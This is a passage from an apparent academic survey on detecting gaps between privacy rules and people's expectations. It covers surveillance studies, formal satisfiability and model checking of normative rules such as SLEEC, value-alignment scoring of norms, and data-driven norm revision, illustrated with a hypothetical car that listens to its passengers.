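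Balsa's paper, a working draft, discusses how organisations could abuse these assessments but does not measure how often they do. According to the paper, supporters expect the assessments to work if organisations consult the people affected, follow a systematic method, publish the results and submit to audits. The GDPR requires consultation only in some circumstances and does not require publication, so a company can meet its legal duty without satisfying all of these conditions.

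Balsa suggests that contextual integrity may offer a better basis for such decisions. In a risk assessment, a lack of evidence about harm favours the company because it keeps the estimated risk low. Under Nissenbaum's test, any departure from existing norms requires justification, even if nobody can estimate the harm. An organisation could include the results of a vignette survey in its assessment so outsiders could see which uses people had rejected and how the organisation had responded.

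### When surveillance becomes normal

Nissenbaum's first step and the vignette survey both depend on what people currently find acceptable. People who get used to a practice may stop objecting to it, so a survey can miss a gap between expectations and rules that it would have found ten years earlier. Researchers should ask separately what people think is usual and what they think is proper, but long experience of being recorded can affect both answers.

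For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 regular users of cars with automated driving features in the United States, 12 of whom drove Teslas. Only three expressed specific privacy concerns about their cars. Most of the others excused the data collection by comparing it with what phones and websites already do. One said of being worried about his privacy, "Maybe I should be but I'm not." Ten considered the collection necessary to improve the software.

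Perry and Ammari interpret this as resignation, meaning that people would like to control their data but feel unable to. Some evidence supports that reading. Drivers who wanted Tesla's most advanced driver assistance had to accept the cabin camera, and one who did was unhappy about it. But some participants may simply have thought the exchange worthwhile, as Perry and Ammari acknowledge, and people who dislike monitoring may be less likely to buy such cars. Perry and Ammari also accept that interviews may understate concern, and they recommend vignettes about particular uses of data.

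The law can influence people's judgements too. In the toy survey, parents who had heard of COPPA rated the flows 0.75 points higher than those who had not. Apthorpe and colleagues worry that the law's existence gives parents a false sense of security, since many toys may violate it. If parents accept a flow because they assume the law makes it safe, their acceptance is poor evidence that the law is adequate.

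A study of smart homes in Jordan shows how the absence of a ban can have a similar effect. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with people from the first round. The interviewees included employers with smart devices at home, domestic workers, officials, labour-law experts and activists. Jordan passed a data protection law in 2023, but the law was unclear about how it applied inside private homes.

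In 2022 the employers mainly justified their cameras by citing safety and trust. By 2025 they more often appealed to the law. One employer said, "The law does not say we cannot use cameras", and another argued that without a prohibition he had a right to use them as he saw fit. The first employer claimed a weak permission, which the second treated as a strong one. Albayaydh and colleagues call this a compliance paradox, in which a law meant to protect privacy made people more aware of privacy but also gave employers a new way to defend surveillance.

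Some domestic workers in Jordan questioned or tried to negotiate the camera monitoring in 2022, but by 2025 workers more often adapted to it. One said she acted for the camera as well as doing her job. Many of these workers are migrants who cannot change employers without their current employer's written approval, so complaining is risky. An activist said, "What appears as acceptance is often survival." If a survey asked these workers whether the cameras were acceptable, they might say yes only because they were afraid.

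The study cannot show that the law caused these changes. Homes acquired many more devices between the two rounds, the study had no comparison country without such a law, and the employer who claimed a right to use cameras took part only in 2025. It is also unclear whether the 2023 law permits the monitoring. If it requires consent inside homes, employers who never asked for consent are breaking a rule that nobody enforces.

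Survey designers can reduce the chance that habit or fear hides a gap between what people expect and what the rules allow. They can keep the ratings from an early survey and repeat the same vignettes years later. If acceptance has risen, they can check whether the safeguards have improved or people have merely lost the ability to refuse. They can also describe a version in which people can refuse without losing anything, such as a car that keeps all its driver assistance when the cabin camera is off. Drivers who accept the camera now but would switch it off in that car are putting up with it for the sake of the assistance. Designers can also include people who have avoided the product, and question workers and passengers in private, away from the employer or owner.

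Giving people better information may help less than hoped. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees, a privacy researcher, obtained her car's data log, which recorded her speed second by second and when the doors opened and closed. She was surprised by the detail but still struggled to name a specific harm.

People can also come to accept a practice for good reasons rather than out of resignation, and surveys alone cannot settle which has happened. The later stages of Nissenbaum's test help here because they do not depend on what people have come to accept. An analyst could object to constant monitoring of a live-in domestic worker because it leaves her nowhere to rest unobserved, even if every household did it and no worker complained. Employers could reply that they need to protect their children, and the analyst would then have to argue that a camera in the nursery meets that need without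 cameras in the rest of the house.

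## Searching for behaviour that keeps every rule and still does harm

Once people have said which uses of information they object to, designers have to find out whether their rules prevent those uses. Reading the rules may be enough if there are only two or three, but if there are thirty, each with its own deadline and exceptions, readers may overlook a harmful sequence of events that the rules allow. Software can search for such sequences if designers write both the rules and the objections in a formal language.

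### The test for insufficient rules

A trace is a time-ordered record of events in one possible run of a system. Let R be the set of rules and C a concern, which is a formal description of behaviour that stakeholders want the rules to prevent. Some traces obey every rule in R, and some contain the behaviour in C. The rules fail to prevent C if any trace does both. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, call such rules insufficient. In symbols, with ∧ for "and":

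R is insufficient for C ⇔ R ∧ C is satisfiable

A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. If R ∧ C is unsatisfiable, C cannot occur as long as everyone obeys the rules.

A gap is an outcome, and insufficient rules may never lead to one, because a company may choose not to do everything the rules allow. Insufficiency is a property of the rules, so designers can test for it before release, when there are no outcomes to assess.

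Rules can also prevent behaviour that stakeholders want. If P describes such a behaviour, then

R is over-restrictive for P ⇔ R ∧ P is unsatisfiable

Both tests use the same calculation and differ only in which answer people want. Feng and colleagues even use the same formula for both. It describes an adequately dressed patient asking a robot to open the curtains, which they treat as a privacy concern in one example and as desirable behaviour in another. The logic does not mark any behaviour as harmful, so people have to decide beforehand which behaviours are harmful.

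### SLEEC and LEGOS-SLEEC

Feng and colleagues write their rules in SLEEC, a language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express. It is close to English, so that lawyers and ethicists can use it without learning to program. One rule for a robot that helps people dress is:

when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen

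"When" introduces the event that triggers the rule, "then" the required response, "within" the deadline and "unless" an exception. Capitalised names are events, and the others are measures, which are facts the system can observe, such as whether the curtains are open. Putting "not" before the response forbids it for the stated period.

Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks a set of rules in three steps:

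1. It translates the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about every event of some kind or about the existence of one. The dressing rule becomes: for every request made while the curtains are closed, there is a start of dressing no more than 10 minutes later.
2. A solver searches for a combination of events, times and measures that makes all the formulas true together.
3. The tool explains the result. If the rules are insufficient, it prints the solver's solution as a trace. If they are over-restrictive, there is no trace to print, so it uses the solver's proof to highlight the clauses that block the wanted behaviour.

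Feng and colleagues give an example of over-restrictive rules in which a robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a patient's fall and leave the patient within 15 minutes of making the call. Each rule may look reasonable by itself, but a robot that follows both must leave within 25 minutes of the fall, when stakeholders wanted it to stay for at least 30.

### The listening car in formal notation

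Suppose the only rule about speech in the car forbids the manufacturer to share data for a day after recording someone, unless it has consent:

R1: when SpeechRecorded then not DataShared within 24 hours unless consent

The concern is that the car records someone without consent and soon shows an advertisement based on what they said. A concern begins with "exists" because it requires its first event to happen, whereas a rule applies only if its trigger happens.

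C: exists SpeechRecorded and not consent while AdFromSpeech within 10 minutes

Write t(s) for the time of an event s, in minutes. The logical versions are then:

- R1: for every SpeechRecorded event s without consent, there is no DataShared event d with t(s) ≤ t(d) ≤ t(s) + 1,440.
- C: there is a SpeechRecorded event s without consent, and an AdFromSpeech event a with t(s) ≤ t(a) ≤ t(s) + 10.

Both can be true together, as in this trace:

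| Minute | Event | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SpeechRecorded | No |
| 2 | AdFromSpeech | No |

The trace contains no DataShared event, so the manufacturer has obeyed R1. The rule is therefore insufficient.

The designers might respond with a ban on analysing speech:

R2: when SpeechRecorded then not SpeechAnalysed within 24 hours unless consent

If the designers check again, the solver can return the same trace, in which the car now chooses an advertisement from speech it has not analysed. This could not happen in reality, but the solver treats event names as arbitrary labels, so the designers have to add the fact that every AdFromSpeech event is also a SpeechAnalysed event. An advertisement at minute 2 would then involve analysis at minute 2, which R2 forbids, so R1 and R2 together are enough to prevent C.

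However, the car might need to analyse speech to notice a call for help:

P: exists SpeechRecorded and not consent while HelpDetected within 1 minute

Once the designers add that detecting such a call also involves analysis, R2 makes P impossible. They could add an exception to R2 for when the car's sensors detect a crash. P would then be possible, but so would C. In the new offending trace, the car crashes, records its passengers and shows them an advertisement for an injury lawyer.

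The exception also helps less than the result for P suggests. A wanted behaviour passes the test if it occurs in even one permitted trace, and P occurs only after a crash. A passenger who has a heart attack in an undamaged car still could not summon help by calling out. The designers would discover this only if they added "and not crashDetected" to P, which would make P impossible again.

A narrower rule works better:

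R3: when SpeechRecorded then not AdFromSpeech within 24 hours unless consent

| Rules | Advertisement chosen from speech | Call for help detected |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Possible | Possible |
| R1 and R2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| R1 and R2 with the crash exception | Possible after a crash | Possible after a crash |
| R1 and R3 | Impossible | Possible |

"Impossible" applies only to the behaviour exactly as C describes it. The manufacturer could keep the transcript and use it for advertising 25 hours later, after R3 has lapsed. It could also charge passengers more if they sound late for a train, which involves no advertisement. Both tests depend on what engineers count as consent. If they record consent as "yes" when the car's owner accepts the terms, the table stays the same and the passengers have no more protection than before.

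Contradictory rules can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose one rule requires the car to delete speech within a minute of recording it, and another forbids deletion for an hour. No trace that contains recorded speech obeys both, so R ∧ C is unsatisfiable for every concern about recorded speech. A real car would still record the speech and break one of the rules. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, therefore advise designers to resolve conflicts before testing for insufficiency.

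### Nine systems and 233 rules

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems at stages from early design to deployment. The systems included a robot for elderly and disabled people, an autonomous agent that diagnoses and treats tree diseases, and software to help self-driving cars give way to emergency vehicles. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams. They reviewed the rules by hand before anyone ran the tool. The tool then took less than a minute per system, and the stakeholders judged whether each issue it reported was relevant or spurious.

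| Issue | Relevant | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Rules insufficient for a concern | 38 | 6 |
| Rules that conflict in some situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundant rule | 8 | 0 |
| Rules that block a wanted behaviour | 2 | 0 |

Insufficiencies were the most common issue, and all nine systems had at least one, even after the manual review. But Feng and colleagues don't report how many concerns they tested, so their results don't show how often the rules prevented a concern.

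The published totals disagree. The table's relevant issues add up to 68, but the abstract gives 62. A separate count of the issues that stakeholders tried to repair comes to 63, with fewer for the self-driving car and the dressing robot. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later version of the tool, also reports 233 rules but only 40 issues. That would match the 38 insufficiencies plus the 2 cases of over-restrictive rules, though the paper does not confirm that these are the issues counted. The 2024 paper gives 38 insufficiencies in both its text and its table.

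The stakeholders debated which concerns were spurious. In one case, they had to consider whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors tracking their health. A patient might value control over her own body more than continuous monitoring. The solver can show that the rules let her disconnect the sensors, but whether they should depends on values. Feng and colleagues attribute the spurious concerns to overly general descriptions.

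Across all types of issue, 60 per cent of the repairs added a rule and 23 per cent refined an existing one. Stakeholders deleted or merged rules much less often. This suggests that most of the problems were gaps in the rules, although 20 of the 52 added rules were for one system, the self-driving car.

The stakeholders who wrote the rules and judged the results also co-authored the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the tool. The evaluation had no control group, so it cannot show whether eight people with more time and no solver would have found the same problems.

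### From a trace to a repair

A trace shows that harm is possible but not which rule to change. The first version of LEGOS-SLEEC made that rule harder to find by printing the value of every measure at every moment. The 2025 version leaves out values unrelated to the concern and lists the rules that mention the same events.

Kolyakov and colleagues compared the two versions with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Two started with the old version and two with the new, and each then switched versions for different systems. All four understood and repaired insufficiencies faster with the new one. On the tree-disease system, for instance, the average time was 63 per cent lower. But different people used the two versions on each system, and with only two people per version, differences in skill could explain much of the improvement. The new version also autocompletes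 what the user types, which saves time whether or not its explanations are better.

The tool gave less help in deciding what to change. For a health-monitoring system, it listed three related rules. One participant found one useful and the other found two, which helped them decide whether to edit a rule or write a new one. For the tree-disease system, it listed nine rules, and one participant used one while the other used four. That system had only 15 rules in the 2024 study, so the tool barely narrowed the search. Kolyakov and colleagues found that with more than four suggestions, using the list was much like reading all the rules, and they acknowledge that diagnoses of insufficiency need more work.

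A list based on shared events is also weak when the problem is a missing rule, because the existing rules may contain no hint of it. In the car example, R1 and C both mention SpeechRecorded, so the tool would list R1 as related. But R1 is a sensible rule about sharing, and the solution was to write a different rule about advertising.

### Model checking with norms

*Revani* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2016) starts from a hospital's norms, what its software can do, and assumptions (for example, that nobody can log in during a power failure). It uses these to build a tree of possible events, in which each branch is one possible sequence. A model checker then tests whether the tree meets each stakeholder's requirement.

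They write requirements in computation tree logic, which distinguishes what must hold on every branch from what need only be possible on some branch. For example, they can require that nobody discloses a patient's information on any branch, and that physicians access a record on at least one. For the car, designers could require that no branch contains an advertisement chosen from speech recorded without consent, and that a call for help is detected on at least one branch. These two kinds of requirement roughly correspond to the tests for insufficient and over-restrictive rules, respectively.

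The tree includes only events that the software and assumptions make possible. If the car's software had to analyse speech before using it to choose an advertisement, no branch would contain an advertisement chosen from unanalysed speech. LEGOS-SLEEC considers any sequence of events that the rules do not exclude, so it can return sequences that the software could not produce, but its users don't have to describe how the software works.

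Kafalı and colleagues can also include branches on which people break norms. One of their requirements is that a physician who opens a patient's record eventually logs out. If no norm requires this, the model checker finds a branch on which she never does. After the designers add a commitment to log out, that branch disappears if the checker assumes everyone keeps their norms, but it returns if violations are possible. Running both checks separates harm that can happen while everyone complies from harm that requires a violation. The insufficiency test detects only the first kind, which designers can address with a new norm. The second kind calls for enforcement or for software that logs people out.

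Revani also suggests revisions to the norms. Any revision it suggests satisfies the requirement in question, but it may not find one even if one exists. Its worked example, in Kafalı's course slides *AI for Privacy* (2017), shows how a successful revision can open a gap. The initial norms forbid physicians to share a patient's information with anyone, but in a disaster physicians must be able to share it with the family. The last revision removes the prohibition on sharing and keeps a separate one on disclosure to outsiders. The system then meets all four of its requirements.

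But none of the remaining norms stops a physician from talking to the family without the patient's consent on an ordinary day, although the scenario allows this only in a disaster. The model checker reports no problem because none of the four requirements covers ordinary days. Keeping the original prohibition except during disasters should also have met the requirements. The revision tool computes several solutions, and a careful designer might have preferred this one, but only after noticing a problem that the requirements did not cover.

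*Desen* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2019) extends the method with more patterns for revising norms. The patterns are based on a definition of when one norm is stronger than another. A prohibition is stronger if it applies in more circumstances or forbids more acts. For instance, a ban on giving patient information to families or third parties at any time is stronger than a ban on giving it to third parties in an emergency. Some patterns relax a norm and add a new duty. In an example from Kafalı's slides, a hospital extends the time before a physician's session expires from 15 minutes to two hours, and the physician commits to logging off.

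For a system to pass, Desen also requires at least one state in which everyone satisfies all the norms. Without this check, a system with contradictory norms could pass simply because nobody could comply with them.

Kafalı describes a preliminary study in which 32 computer science graduate students wrote norms for short scenarios, some with the patterns and some without. He scored their norms against a reference answer. In the later paper, Kafalı and colleagues report that a design process based on the patterns helped people with little experience of norms or conceptual modelling. Such a score measures how well people turn stated requirements into norms, and a student who noticed a harm missing from the reference answer would get no credit for it.

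### Concerns that nobody has written down

A solver or model checker tests only the concerns and requirements that people give it. In Revani, Kafalı and colleagues assume that stakeholders have made their requirements explicit and that the requirements are consistent with one another. If a set of rules passes for twenty concerns, designers have a guarantee about only those twenty. Strava could have proved that its heatmap never showed activity inside a user's privacy zone, but that proof would not have ruled out the heatmap revealing military bases.

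People who write both the rules and the concerns are likely to miss the same harms in both. Interviews and surveys can add other people's concerns, but some are hard to express as events and measures. For example, a passenger may gradually become more guarded with her friends because cars record her, but no event in any single ride would show that change.

Passing the test can also make people more confident than they should be. Feng, Marsso and colleagues asked pairs of professionals to write rules for a robot that assists people with dementia. A lawyer and a doctor had guidance on matching principles to the robot's capabilities but no automated checks, and they wrote 57 rules with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist had the same guidance and the checks, and they finished with 26 rules and no remaining issues. People who tested for insufficient and over-restrictive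 rules became more confident that they had written enough rules. Their confidence was justified for the concerns they had tested, but the 26 rules could still permit a harm that neither the philosopher nor the psychologist had considered.

Language models might help by proposing concerns. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 for a related task, supplying common-sense facts that a solver lacks, such as the fact that a device cannot mute its notifications and send its user a warning at the same time. GPT-4 generated 103 candidate facts about the nine systems from the earlier study, and a majority of reviewers accepted 53 of them. With those added, the solver found 6 new conflicts and 7 new redundancies.

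None was an insufficiency, but this does not count against language models, because adding facts can never reveal one. A new fact only rules traces out, so if no trace satisfied both R and C before, none will afterwards. Facts can remove false alarms, such as the advertisement chosen from unanalysed speech, but somebody has to write a new concern to find a new gap. Feng and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to do that, and models have improved greatly since, so their study is poor evidence of how well a current model would write new concerns.

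It is worth trying a language model for suggesting concerns, because people can reject a mistaken one with no loss except time. A mistaken fact is more serious because it can hide a gap by excluding a trace that could really happen, which is why people had to review all of GPT-4's suggestions. Designers could give a model the system's events and a list of the people the system affects, including those who never use it, and ask how each person might be harmed. They could then translate the answers into SLEEC and run them through the solver, which would discard those that the rules already prevent. People would need to judge only the remaining traces.

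The model would also have to suggest events missing from the designers' list. If the list has no event for reusing an old transcript, no concern built from the list can describe using that transcript to advertise to a passenger the next day. A model trained on news reports could easily suggest harms like those of Strava's heatmap or Target's pregnancy score. It is less clear whether the model would anticipate a harm that nobody has written about.

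## Measuring outcomes in simulations and running systems

A solver can find a harmful sequence of events only if somebody has described it. Designers who measure outcomes still have to name a value and decide how to measure it, but they don't have to guess which events will harm it. They can run the rules in a simulation, or collect records from the real system, and look for cases where the value is harmed even though everyone follows the rules. Compliance figures alone cannot reveal these cases, because compliance may be perfect even when the rules have a serious gap.

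### Scoring a norm by its effects

Chopra and Singh's Definition 1 gives a yes-or-no result for a whole system. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) instead calculate a number for how well a single norm aligns with a single value. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that cause transitions between them. A series of transitions is a path. Adding a norm changes which states the actions lead to. Under a 20 per cent income tax, for example, a worker paid a salary of 100 gains 80 instead of 100.

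The alignment of a norm n with a value v, for a person or software agent α, is

Algn(n, v, α) = [ Σₚ Σ_d Prf(s, s′) ] / Σₚ length(p)

- p is a path that is possible once n applies, and Σₚ adds up over all such paths.
- d numbers the transitions in a path, and Σ_d adds up over them.
- s is the state before transition d, and s′ is the state after it.
- Prf(s, s′) is how much α prefers s′ to s as far as v is concerned, from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better).
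- length(p) is the number of transitions in p.

The result is the average change in preference per transition. A positive number means the norm tends to lead to states that α prefers, and a negative one means the opposite.

Suppose n forbids the car's manufacturer from sharing passengers' speech with other companies, v is privacy, and α is a passenger. Only two paths are possible.

| Path | Transition | Preference |
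|---|---|---|
| A | The car records a conversation | −0.2 |
| A | The car chooses an advertisement from it | −0.6 |
| A | The car deletes the recording | +0.2 |
| B | The passenger mutes the microphone | +0.2 |

The preferences add up to −0.4 over four transitions, so the alignment is −0.1. Neither path involves sharing, so the manufacturer obeys n on both, and the negative score comes entirely from conduct that the norm allows. The passenger only had to rate the states, and nobody had to describe that conduct as a concern beforehand.

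The score depends on the averaging method. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the measure but averages within each path first and then across paths. Path A then scores −0.2 and path B +0.2, so the norm's alignment is 0 instead of −0.1. Both versions count every path equally, however rarely it occurs. If 99 rides in 100 followed path A, weighting the paths by frequency would lower the original score from −0.1 to about −0.2. Sierra and colleagues accept that equal weights are unrealistic and suggest using probabilities where designers know them.

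The formula measures change, which is a more serious problem for finding gaps. In an example from Barez and Torr, a car that always drives slowly is safe throughout but scores 0 for safety because its state never improves. A car that was already recording everyone when the path began, and never stopped, would also score 0 for privacy. Designers can avoid this by starting each path before the practice begins or by scoring the states themselves.

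Deletion causes a related problem. One way to calculate a preference is to give each state a score and subtract the old score from the new one. Adding these changes along a path leaves only the difference between the scores of its first and last states. If the car records a conversation and later deletes it, the total is zero, even if an employee listened to the recording in between.

Sierra and colleagues tested their measure on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The researchers compared no tax, a tax of one third, and a progressive tax that took 5 from a gain of 9, 3 from a gain of 6 and nothing from a gain of 3. Most systems have too many paths to list, so they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds each.

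They also tried four ways of measuring the value "equality". When one player always cooperated and the other chose at random, the progressive tax did best on a measure based only on the gap between the players' total gains. The three tax rules tied on two measures that combined equality with the player's own gain. On the fourth, which counted only the player's own gain, having no tax ranked first and the progressive tax ranked last. The fourth is hardly a measure of equality, but the two combined measures reflect views that people hold. So a designer and stakeholders could agree that equality matters and still rank the rules differently.

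### A simulated tax system

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023) reprints a larger experiment, first published with Carles Sierra in 2022. It simulates 200 agents with random initial wealth, 10 of whom always try to evade tax. In each round, an authority divides the population into fifths by wealth and taxes each at its own rate. It catches and fines some evaders, invests the money at a 5 per cent return, and pays it all back in shares that also vary by wealth. A search program looks for the tax rates, shares, fines and chance of detection that best promote a given value after ten rounds.

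Unlike Sierra and colleagues, Montes scores only the final state, so a bad state that persists to the end gets a bad score. The measure of equality is

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The measure of fairness is based on the idea that evasion should not pay:

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth) − 1

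Both scores therefore run from −1 to 1.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best rules for equality brought the Gini index down to 0.025, which is almost complete equality. But their fairness score was −0.28, which means that only 36 per cent of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. Montes reports that most evaders became the richest people in the population, because they kept their own money and still received a share of everyone else's. Someone who measured only equality would have missed this.

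The evaders broke a rule, so their success is a failure of enforcement, not a gap. The rules tuned for fairness come closer to creating a gap. They moved money away from the wealth groups where evaders tended to be, which also impoverished many agents who had paid all their taxes. The fairness score measures only where the evaders end up, so it leaves out this harm. If the stakeholders had said that honest taxpayers should not lose out, the result would be a gap, because neither those taxpayers nor the authority had broken a rule.

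Montes also estimates how much each rule contributes to a result, using the Shapley value from game theory. This is a weighted average of how much the score changes when the rule is added to each possible combination of the other rules. The tax rates accounted for 0.50 of the improvement in equality, and the other three rules together for only 0.11. Redistribution, detection and fines each contributed between 0.42 and 0.46 to fairness, and the tax rates contributed 0.19. A designer who wanted to know why honest agents were losing money could calculate the same figures for their wealth. However, a Shapley value can be calculated only for a rule that exists. In the listening car, it could show that the ban on sharing does little for privacy, but not that a ban on advertising is missing.

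In this model, evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, whatever the tax rate or the fine. Montes chose this to keep the example simple and says the model is not a reliable picture of tax policy. Real taxpayers would react by moving money or working less, and real passengers might stop talking in cars that listen to them. A simulation can reveal a gap that depends on such reactions only if its designers have modelled them.

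### Comparing obedience with violation

In a running system, designers can observe how people behave. Davide Dell'Anna, Mehdi Dastani and Fabiano Dalpiaz developed a way to use these observations to check whether obeying a norm helps achieve the objective behind it.

*Reasoning about Norms Revision*, an early paper by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), gives an example in which obeying a norm defeats the system's objective. A road is 10 km long, and the objective is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on it. The norm limits cars to 15 km/h, with a €10,000 fine for speeding. A car that obeys takes at least 40 minutes, so it cannot meet the objective. Raising the limit to 20 km/h would let cars finish in 30 minutes. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that cutting the fine to €5 would have a similar effect, because more drivers would speed. Raising the limit seems better, since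 even a low fine penalizes drivers for going fast enough to meet the objective.

Such conflicts are harder to spot when they depend on traffic, weather and other drivers. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, in *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, therefore estimate them from data. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables pointing to it. Here the variables include whether drivers obeyed a norm and whether the system met its objective. As records come in, the software updates the tables and compares two probabilities:

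P(objective met | norm obeyed) and P(objective met | norm broken)

If the first is much higher, the norm helps and the authority should enforce it. If the second is higher, as on the slow road, the norm does harm. If they are about equal, obeying the norm makes little difference to the objective.

Suppose a robotaxi company records 1,000 rides. Everyone obeys every norm on 950 of them, and passengers later object to a loss of privacy on 190 of those. Somebody breaks a norm on the other 50, and passengers object on 10. The objection rate is 20 per cent in both groups, so knowing whether a ride complied doesn't help the company predict whether passengers will object. Of the 200 objections, 95 per cent concern rides on which nobody broke a rule, which strongly suggests a gap between following the rules and protecting privacy.

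The second rate is based on only 50 rides, 10 of which drew objections, so the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 33 per cent. There are fewer violations to compare when people comply more, and none if software makes violations impossible. The company can still calculate the objection rate among compliant rides without any violations, and should investigate if it is high.

Equal rates can also be misleading if the rides differ in some other way. The table divides the same 1,000 rides by whether the passenger was alone.

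| Objections | Every norm obeyed | A norm broken |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger alone | 19 of 475 (4%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Passengers together | 171 of 475 (36%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All rides | 190 of 950 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

In both groups, rides with violations led to objections more often than compliant rides. The overall rates are equal only because most violations happened on rides with one passenger, who had nobody to talk to and little to object to. A Bayesian network can account for this if it includes the number of passengers as a variable. The place to look for the gap is among compliant rides with several passengers, 36 per cent of which led to an objection. If the company stopped every violation and those rides then had the same objection rates as the other compliant ones, total objections would fall only from 200 to about 195. To reduce them much further, the company would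 have to restrict something that its norms currently allow.

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) adds an estimate of what drivers want, which helps predict how they will respond to a different sanction. In a traffic simulator, its strategies for choosing a new sanction reached an answer faster than strategies that did not use the network. *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) reports that a version that handles several norms quickly found the best revisions of the original norms in simulated traffic.

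These revisions change only the sanctions, which can work when the norms cover the right conduct but too many or too few people obey them. They cannot solve the problem in the robotaxi example, because no fine for sharing speech will stop a company from using that speech internally. Comparing the rates is still useful there, since it would show the company that it needs to look for a missing rule instead of adjusting fines.

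### Deriving a rule from records

Software can also propose the missing rule. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) start with a set of traces from a running system, each labelled by whether the system met its objective. They look for a norm that every bad trace breaks and no good trace breaks. If the objective of a traffic system is to avoid collisions, a ban on collisions would be useless because drivers don't directly control whether they collide. But if collisions always follow very high speeds in the data, the software can propose a speed limit.

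This approach suits gaps in the rules because people only have to say which rides went wrong, whereas a solver would need the harm described in the language of the rules. Suppose passengers objected whenever the car chose an advertisement from their speech, and never otherwise. The software could propose that once a car has recorded speech, it must not choose an advertisement from it until the ride ends. A designer would then have to check that the rule addresses the real cause of the objections. If everyone who objected was also going to a hospital, a ban on driving to hospitals would fit the records equally well.

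Each prohibition in this method has a condition that brings it into force, a forbidden state and a deadline that ends it. Each state in the records could belong to any combination of these three parts, including none, so each state has 8 possibilities. Only 10 distinct states produce 8¹⁰ candidate prohibitions, more than a billion.

Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prohibition exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly in every case. The same holds for obligations, for sets of norms, and for finding the smallest change to an existing norm that makes it fit the data. This last problem matters when people have accepted a norm and would resist a completely new one. The proofs concern the worst case, so they do not rule out methods that usually work well.

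Sometimes no suitable norm exists. Dell'Anna and colleagues give a good trace that passes through states s₁, s₂ and s₃, and a bad one that passes through s₁, s₁, s₂ and s₃. They differ only in that s₁ lasts twice as long in the bad trace, and no norm of this form can distinguish between them. Suppose each step is a minute and s₁ means that the microphone is on. Passengers might accept one minute of recording so the car can process a command, but object to two. The company could solve this by also logging whether the microphone has been on for more than a minute, which would make the second minute a different state. But it would need to know that duration mattered when it decided what to log.

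*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) used a city traffic simulator to test a practical method of revising norms. The revised norms were significantly more accurate than the original ones at telling adequate behaviour from inadequate behaviour, but classifying past behaviour accurately does not guarantee better behaviour in future. A company banned from choosing advertisements during a ride might send them to the passenger's phone afterwards. Records from before the ban would contain no examples of this, so the company's designers would have to collect new records and run the method again.

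### Value-norm equilibrium

Each of these methods requires someone to choose an objective, and people's values may change afterwards. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), including Murukannaiah and Singh, propose monitoring values and norms together for as long as the system runs. A system is in value-norm equilibrium when its members' values and its norms are aligned, so that people can follow both. This equilibrium may not last, because members join and leave, their priorities shift, and technology and laws change. Coming close to equilibrium may be good enough, and some disobedience may be healthy.

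Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish six kinds of misalignment, and most of their examples come from a pandemic.

| What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | A vaccination mandate applies to someone who objects to it |
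| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement outlasts the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

The lung patient is in much the same position as the passenger in the listening car. If no norm requires masks, the colleagues do nothing forbidden by going without them, but they put the patient at risk. The objector to the mandate resembles Hope, whose privacy suffered because Frank had to keep his promise. But none of the six categories refers to outcomes. Harm that builds up from many permitted acts, as with the Strava heatmap, fits none of them well, because it doesn't come from any one person's action or from a norm that somebody opposes.

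Ajmeri and colleagues argue that compliance rates are necessary but not sufficient. A high rate doesn't reveal whether people agree with a norm or only fear the penalty, or how far the norm promotes their values. They suggest three further sources of evidence:

- **Observable events.** These include people breaking norms, challenging them or losing trust in institutions. One violation may be noise, but a pattern suggests misalignment.
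- **Deliberate tests.** A person could break a norm in a low-risk way that promotes a value, and explain why.
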